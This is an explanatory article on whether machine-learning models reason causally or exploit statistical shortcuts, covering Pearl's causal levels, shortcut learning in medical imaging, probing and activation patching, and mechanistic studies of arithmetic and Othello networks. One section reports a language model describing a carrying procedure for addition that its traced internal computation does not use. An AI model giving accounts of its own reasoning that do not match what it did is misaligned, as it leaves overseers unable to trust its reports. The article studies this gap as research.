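# Whether Learned Models Reason Causally and Scientifically or Only Recognize Statistical Patterns

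## The question and the tests that bear on it

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn their behavior from data. Training adjusts a large number of numerical parameters until the program's outputs match the training examples. Such models now forecast the weather, predict protein shapes, read medical images and answer questions in ordinary language. A model can predict well because it has captured something about the process that produces the data, or because it has found correlations that happen to hold in the training set but fail once conditions change. Researchers disagree about how far each description fits current models and about which tests could decide the matter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science as "far from settled."

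### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. The lowest level, *association*, concerns statistical dependence between quantities that an observer records without changing anything. The second, *intervention*, concerns the effect of setting a quantity from outside, as an experimenter does when a coin toss decides which patients get a drug. Pearl writes setting X to x as do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone made X equal x in every case. The top level, *counterfactuals*, concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each step up requires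 stronger assumptions or better data.

A hypothetical hospital record shows how much association and intervention can differ. Two hundred patients have the same disease, half mild and half severe. Doctors give a drug mostly to the patients with severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
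| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Within each severity group, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher among patients who took the drug. Over all patients, it was lower among those who took the drug (58%) than among those who did not (72%), so the bottom row alone could suggest that the drug does harm. The reversal arises because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause that can make two quantities associated even when neither causes the other. A *causal graph* is a diagram with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. Here the arrows are severity → drug, severity → recovery and drug → recovery.

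If that graph is right, the effect of an intervention follows by arithmetic. The observed recovery rate with the drug weights the two groups by their share of the drug-takers, which is 20% mild and 80% severe: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Giving the drug to everyone removes the influence of severity on who takes it, so each group now counts by its share of all patients: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The same sum for giving it to no one is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The drug therefore raises recovery from 60% to 70%. In general, where a recorded variable Z accounts for all of the confounding,

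P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The correct answer depends on the graph. Suppose instead that the doctors had given the drug at random to patients who all started alike, and that the drug itself made the disease severe in many of them. The arrow between drug and severity would then point the other way. The table would be the same, but the correct answer would be 58% recovery with the drug and 72% without. We cannot tell from the table alone which account is right (there is a general proof that observations do not fully determine the effects of interventions). We would need an experiment or outside knowledge, such as that the doctors recorded severity before they prescribed the drug.

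Even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions unanswered. A randomized trial on the severe patients would find 50% recovery with the drug and 40% without. The drug might help 10 patients in every 100 recover and harm nobody. But the trial would give the same two figures if, in every 100 patients, the drug cured 50 who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevented 40 others from recovering. In the table, 40 severe patients took the drug and did not recover, and anywhere from 0 to 32 of them might have recovered without it.

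The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the line between intervention and counterfactual is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts this objection and Pearl's reply that the levels still differ strongly in a technical sense, though the paper's own results also put the boundary in question. Wherever one draws the line, the two imagined patient populations have the same trial outcome but differ at the level of individuals, which matters to anyone asking why a given patient died.

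Pearl long held that systems which learn only from associations cannot answer questions about interventions. Written text complicates this, because books and papers report experiments and state causes. Pearl told Amstat News (2023), "You can learn a lot of causal information from books." A language model may therefore repeat other people's correct causal conclusions, which is a different ability from working out new ones.

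### Shortcuts

A model trained on the hospital's records, without the column for severity, would learn that patients on the drug recover less often. Its predictions would stay accurate as long as the doctors kept the same prescribing habits. A *shortcut* is a correlation like this, which gives right answers on the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning that seem separate all come from relying on shortcuts, and that animals and human students may be prone to this too.

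In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this type to audit them. In the usual training data, the positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers, while the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as in lettering or cropping, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

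The networks did well on new images from the same sources as their training images, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested some less troubling explanations for the drop. Simpler networks generalized no better. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease made the task at the new hospitals more like the one in training, but it did not close the gap.

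The researchers then computed maps of the pixels that most influenced each output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the small letters marking the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the collections. To confirm that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output far less. Both figures come from a single pair of images, so their exact size means little, but the comparison with random patches suggests that editing alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

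Better data collection can fix some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect one specific shortcut each. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and Janizek, interviewed for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, advised that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, so that an image's source doesn't reveal its diagnosis. That may not be enough by itself, because when the two researchers trained networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, the networks again did well on images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere.

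Newer models have the same problem. Vision-language models answer written questions about images, such as whether a colonoscopy frame shows a polyp. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models on images in which software had replaced the lesion with plausible tissue. The models had answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original lesion images, and they still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of cases after it was erased. None reported a lesion on a blank gray image, so their answers depended on the picture, but often on something in it other than the lesion. Software erasure can leave traces of disease, and specialist readers accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures in one sample. On those 20, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time.

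### Prediction, mechanism and explicit reasoning

The question of whether a model "reasons causally" combines several properties, and a model can have one without the others. One is that the model correctly predicts what happens under intervention, however it does so. In the hospital example, it would answer 70% when asked about giving the drug to everyone and 60% when asked about giving it to no one. Even a lookup table of trial results passes this test for the drug on trial, though it is no help with a different dose.

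Another is that the model contains a mechanism whose parts correspond to those of the real process and interact in the same way. Researchers often call this a *world model*, an internal representation of a system's state and how it changes. The usual rival explanation is a collection of *heuristics*, rules that each give right answers for only some inputs. Enough heuristics can give the right answer to every case in a test without reproducing the real process. Conversely, a network might contain the correct recovery rates for mild and severe patients and still output 58%, because it was trained to match the records of that one hospital.

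Scientists usually take reasoning to also involve explicitly forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments and revising them. A researcher puzzled by the hospital table would write down both explanations, that severe patients get the drug and that the drug makes patients severe. The researcher would then look for a *discriminating experiment*, one for which rival hypotheses predict different results, such as assigning the drug by coin toss. If the doctors' choices produced the pattern, about 70% of patients should recover with the drug and 60% without it. If the drug worsens the disease, the figures should be about 58% and 72%. The researcher then drops whichever explanation fails. A weather model does none of this but may still predict well. A language model can produce a *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working towards an answer, that reads like such an inquiry. Separate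 tests are needed to determine whether the steps are sound and whether the answer depended on them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most common evidence is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. If the two sets do not overlap, high accuracy rules out mere memorization of individual examples. It does not show whether the model learned a mechanism or a shortcut, since a shortcut is by definition accurate on such data. It may not even show that the model used its input.

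In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems, two of which never received an image. One of these text-only systems scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that did receive the image. On a subset where every named finding was present, so that answering "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, it reached 91.8%. Results like these are why an accuracy figure needs a *baseline*, a simple method that the model must beat before its success means anything. Some systems did respond to the X-ray, but even these changed only 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers when the researchers swapped it for one from another patient with the opposite diagnosis.

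An *out-of-distribution test* uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. A second hospital might see the same disease and use the same drug, but treat 80 of its 100 mild patients and 20 of its 100 severe ones. Recovery would then be 82% among patients who take the drug and 48% among those who do not. The drug's effect is unchanged, but its association with recovery has reversed. A model that had learned only the first hospital's overall rates would be badly wrong, while one that accounted for severity would still be right.

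Failure on such a test is informative, but the model may have relied on a shortcut or learned a real relation that is different in the new setting. DeGrave and colleagues relabeled their images to distinguish between these possibilities. Success is harder to interpret, because a shortcut can also work in the new setting. In their X-ray collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images at both the old and new hospitals, so a network could exploit positioning at either. The networks kept half of their performance at the new hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for less than that half.

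Tests are more informative when they change one thing at a time and include a control. Gurram and colleagues paired each erased lesion with an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, which left the lesion intact. A model that only reacts to signs of editing would respond to both versions alike. The researchers also trained a small model on images edited in this way, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. But the improvement did not carry over to unedited images of the same organ. On 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, the trained model did no better than the model they had started from.

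Tests on inputs and outputs give little direct evidence about mechanism, so researchers examine the network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each input. A *probe* is a small predictor trained to read some quantity from these activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each input with the quantity of interest, such as the severity of a patient's illness. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, w · h + b, whose weights the researcher fits on some of the inputs and tests on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method's wide use in language research and its limitations. One limitation is that a large probe can learn to compute the quantity from more basic information in the activations, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns. Its success then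 reflects the probe's own abilities more than the model's.

If a small probe succeeds, it shows only that the model's activations are associated with a quantity. The model may carry the information without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an evaluation, across 34 medical centers, of 20 models for microscope images of tissue. Several of the models organized images more strongly by center than by biology. This is reason to suspect that their diagnoses rely on the center, but the review cautions that being able to decode the center from a model's activity does not show that they do. Further experiments that deliberately tied center to diagnosis did connect the decodable information to the models' diagnoses.

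*Internal interventions* change a model's activity to test whether its output changes as a hypothesis about its mechanism predicts. They apply Pearl's do() to the network itself. The most common form, activation patching, overwrites activations in one run with activations saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome." The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one word position with the corresponding activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris," that activation was sufficient to produce the change in that context. If the output doesn't change, the information that distinguishes the two prompts probably lies elsewhere.

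This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it is easy to read too much into it. A component that can change the output may not be one the output normally requires, and other components may be able to change it too. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, disabling them one at a time changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests no further will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much one-at-a-time patching can miss in an idealized case where the components connect linearly. If the output is a cubic polynomial in the activity of k components, it has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 free coefficients, and patching the components singly supplies at most 3k + 1 independent constraints. Two components give 7 constraints for 10 coefficients. Five give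 16 for 56, which leaves 71% of the dimensions untested.

It is less clear how much this matters in trained networks. Kadu and colleagues checked one connection in a much-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. Altering the upstream component changed the downstream one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, a result they regard as exploratory. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examined the same circuit more broadly and found components whose importance patching missed or overstated, because their effects depended on the state of other components. The two findings are compatible, since a small change at one connection does not rule out larger ones elsewhere in the circuit.

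Published claims are often stronger than such evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with Pearl's levels. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, for instance when a paper described a successful probe in words that imply a cause. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes," and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers on the inner workings of networks and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

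Internal interventions, even careful ones, also leave open how a model relates to the world. The COVID-19 networks presumably contained activity that tracked the lettering on the X-rays. A probe could have read that activity, and patching it would have changed the diagnosis. The experiment would have uncovered a real mechanism in the network, but that mechanism would still have been a shortcut. To show that a model has captured the process behind its data, researchers must compare what they find inside the model with that process. This is easiest when they already know the process completely, as in arithmetic or a board game.

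## What has been found inside networks trained on arithmetic and Othello

Most of the networks that researchers have decoded in detail are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, numbers or moves in a game, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between positions in the sequence, and simple units called neurons then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token that could come next.

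### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2, because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received the numbers as 113 arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 follows 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

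The trained network answered almost all of the held-out pairs correctly, and its weights revealed how. It first turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the point goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers now amounts to adding two angles, which the network does with identities from school trigonometry:

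cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network needs no separate step for the clock's wraparound.

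The same procedure can add 3 and 4 modulo 5 by hand. With k = 1, each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is two steps around the circle. The scores for the five candidates are:

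| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(72° × (7 − c)) | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The answer is 2, as it should be, since 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

With 113 positions, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, a candidate eight positions away from the right answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At k = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

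A formula can fit a network's behavior even if the network doesn't use it. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the computation (*ablation*) and measured the loss, a standard measure of prediction error. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This second test also guards against the redundancy that can mislead one-at-a-time patching, because it leaves no backup component. The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Erasing the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

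### Why the general method appears late

The network memorized its training pairs early, then failed on new pairs for thousands more passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that gradual changes inside the network led up to it. They tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies it finally used, and how badly it would do on its training pairs without them. Both measures began to change after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs did.

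The change depended on weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks the network's weights. Memorizing thousands of answers takes larger weights than the circular method does. While both were present, the memorized answers caused errors on new pairs, and accuracy jumped once weight decay had removed them. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalized. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes one account of grokking in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose the general method if it trained further on too little data.

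According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron, and their random starting sizes and alignment determine which one dominates. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures standing for the numbers, so the circular method is not limited to transformers that read symbols.

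Modular multiplication at first seemed to work differently. Networks learned it, but their activity appeared to involve nearly every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the mathematical tool researchers used. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 5, for instance, 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5, which wraps around to 1 because the powers repeat every four steps. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Once researchers order the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies again stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

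### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models, with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each answer was a single token, so the model had to produce 158 in one step.

Patching showed that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers of Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. That is 1.5% of the neurons in each layer. Many had simple roles. One became active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. Types like these covered 91% of the important neurons.

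Together, such rules can produce an exact answer that none produces alone. Suppose one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180, another favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and tested the idea by disabling one type of rule at a time. On problems to which the disabled rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, presumably no further because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell less on other problems. When the intact model made mistakes, it had applicable rules, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support than on problems it got right. In a model whose training history was public, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a general method replacing them later.

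Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described much the same models differently. They found that the models represent a number both as a position on a line and as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 8 and 158 share a position. The models then appear to combine these circles much as the small network does. To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the model's activity for a number with a reconstruction from only nine terms. On addition problems, the reconstruction had about 86% of the effect of the original activity. It did worse than a generic compression of the activity on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the circles are probably only part of how these models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that some small transformers solve modular addition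 by a different procedure, nicknamed "Pizza," so the circles do not establish one universal method.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 implements a heuristic, but its response is also periodic, with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that periodic features play a part but thought they explained only part of what the model does. Whether to call a collection of such neurons an algorithm depends partly on how systematically they work together.

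*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier probes had shown that it represents months on a circle, which suggested that it would find the answer by moving around that circle, as the small network does. The circle is present at the word "August," but the model does not appear to use it for the calculation.

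The evidence comes from patching activity between prompts in both directions. Activity from the prompt "6+8=" made a question about months produce "February." Activity from "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. When Llama named the wrong month for longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, patching still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert a sum such as 30 into a month. In one layer, 28 neurons do much of this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, in clusters that each handle a different period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete." To change the answer, the researchers had to amplify the circular signals to many times their natural size.

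*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same problems written as equations, Python code and short stories, and found that the models used many of the same heuristic neurons for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. These neurons help produce the answer, so the copied activity may have carried the answer itself into the failed run. The result therefore shows that the failed run had usable neurons in the wrong state, but not what caused that state.

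Still, the methods these models learn do not always generalize. Llama can work out that six months after August is February, but Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that the language models tested look only one digit ahead for a carry when adding. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so that depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. When two numbers are added, a column of random digits adds up to exactly 9 in 10% of cases. With three numbers, column totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous, and these make up 20% of cases. This fits the paper's finding that looking one digit ahead works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

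Researchers have not settled on one account of these findings. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes carrying as a continuous quantity that the model rounds imperfectly, rather than as a discrete step. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of language model arithmetic as an open problem. Much of the evidence also comes from small models answering in one step. Decoding that step does not show how well a model would do if it wrote out its working and could use what it had written.

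### The gap between a calculation and its explanation

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes their method, which replaces part of the model with an approximation made of more interpretable components, called features. The researchers then follow how one feature influences another and check important links by changing the features in the real model.

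Haiku calculated the sum along two parallel paths. One estimated its size, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, with something like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This school method does give 95, but the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation. In their account, a model learns what explanations of addition look like from human text. The circuits that do the adding emerge as training adjusts the weights until the answers are right, so the model's explanation need not match its calculation.

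The same gap can arise in any explanation given after the fact. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model produces its explanation in a separate computation, with the answer already available. That computation may never use the information that led to the answer. Reading more explanations cannot show whether it does, because a model might use that information without mentioning it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training can close the gap, on the hypothesis that a model has better access to its own internals than another model does.

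People can also be wrong about how their own minds work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reviews introspection research in which participants gave confident but incorrect reports, and misleading feedback swayed them most when their internal evidence was weak. A false account of one's own method is therefore poor evidence that no reasoning took place, but Haiku's description of carrying cannot count as evidence that Haiku carried.

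The model also used its memorized table of last digits in calculations that were not written as addition problems. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in citations of academic journals. For volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, the model predicted 1995 as the publication year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9," the prediction changed to 1998.

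### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a more complex test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the whole board.

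Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares on which players placed discs, with each of the 60 squares represented by an arbitrary symbol. It was not given the board layout, the disc colors or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

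To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves. Only 0.02% of this copy's predictions were illegal. It cannot have memorized the test sequences, because they were all new to it, but it may have seen some of the test positions before, since different sequences can lead to the same position.

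Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, while probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The extra layer alone does not explain the improvement, since the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network.

The next experiment tested whether the model used this information. The researchers adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions on the same altered boards. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could reach,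 with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so stored responses to familiar positions are unlikely to explain the result.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and Lee, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, the same internal signal means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe trained to detect fixed colors fails. With the labels changed, linear probes worked, and adding simple vectors to the model's activations could steer its predictions. As with modular multiplication, the network's method looked complicated until researchers described it in the right terms.

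The result holds across different models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models of different designs on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. Researchers have since used fine-tuning to test whether an Othello model's representation carries over to new tasks, which probing alone does not test.

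These experiments reveal little about how the model computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that it uses many local rules rather than the single general rule for trapping discs that a programmer would write. Roughly, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved if that player placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because it does not check whose discs are on B4 and C4. Later layers usually correct these errors.

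The model chooses legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a particular move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these almost perfectly. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of only 1.5%. Disabling them in the last layer raised that probability by 15%, which suggests that the last-layer neurons suppress moves. Other neurons track how far the game has progressed, a useful heuristic because corner squares are rarely playable early on. The researchers could not rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used decision trees to automate the search for such rules.

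It may be unfair to expect a single rule. In a discussion of the 2024 findings, one commenter pointed out that which discs flip now depends on which discs flipped earlier, but the model finishes working out the board state only in its later layers. Its early layers cannot use that result when they process the next move. With eight layers, many local rules that correct one another could be close to the best possible solution. On this view, the model relies on heuristics more because its time for calculation is limited than because it failed to capture the game.

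### From an algorithm to reasoning

Some philosophers take these cases as evidence of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding." *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns a hidden model of a game from move data alone. There is a good case for this view, because both networks, unlike the COVID-19 networks, contain mechanisms that track real structure. The small arithmetic network replaced thousands of separate answers with one compact method that also worked on new cases. Othello-GPT's moves changed correctly when researchers altered its internal representation of the board, even to impossible positions.

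Reasoning in the scientist's sense requires more than containing a correct procedure. A pocket calculator contains one for addition, but it did not work out how to add. The modular network applies its method but has no way to consider the Pizza procedure as an alternative, look for a case where the two would differ or revise its method in response. The method came from training, which gradually adjusted random starting weights under pressure to keep them small. In Othello-GPT, the researchers created the counterfactual boards by changing the network's activity from outside. Their edits establish that its predictions depend on a board representation, but not that the model itself considers what would follow if a disc were a different color.

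A model's use of heuristics also doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. People who multiply long numbers on paper rely on memorized single-digit products, and their reasoning lies in how they combine them. Haiku uses its last-digit table in a comparable way when it works out the date of a journal article. To judge whether a model reasons, one would have to study how it selects and combines such heuristics over several steps.

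A chess network comes closer to this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in certain positions its choice of current move depends on these representations. Looking ahead is part of what people mean by reasoning in chess, and Leela does some of it within a single pass through the network. But the evidence covers only some positions, and chess has fixed rules that the network does not have to discover by experiment.

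Arithmetic and Othello are also unusually easy settings in which to learn a true mechanism. Each pair of numbers has exactly one correct sum, and each sequence of Othello moves leads to exactly one board. There is no hidden confounder, so a model that fits all the data must agree with the real rule. In the hospital example, a model without the severity column could fit the records as well as possible and still be wrong about the drug's effect. Weight decay would not correct this error. It favored the circular method over memorization because the circular method fitted the data with smaller weights, and it would likewise favor a shortcut that is simpler than the true cause.

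## Whether predicting planetary orbits teaches a model gravity

Unlike arithmetic and Othello, planetary motion has two well-known accounts that fit the same data, and only one involves gravity. In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This describes the path without explaining it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from the force with which the sun pulls on each planet, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

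### Two ways to predict the next position

A program that receives a planet's past positions could predict the next one in either way. The Keplerian method fits an ellipse to the whole record and continues along it. The Newtonian method needs only the last two positions, which show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. It computes the acceleration a that gravity causes at the current position r, then takes one small step of length Δt in time:

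r_next = 2r − r_prev + a(Δt)²

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), G times the sun's mass M equals 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would repeat its last displacement and arrive at 2r − r_prev = (1.020, 0.199). At a distance of 1, gravity accelerates it towards the sun by GM/r² = 1, so a = (−1, 0) and a(Δt)² = (−0.04, 0). The planet therefore moves to (0.980, 0.199).

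The Keplerian method gives the same answer. The ellipse that best fits a longer record of this orbit is a circle of radius 1, and the planet moves 0.2 radians around it in each step. The next position is therefore (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), or (0.980, 0.199).

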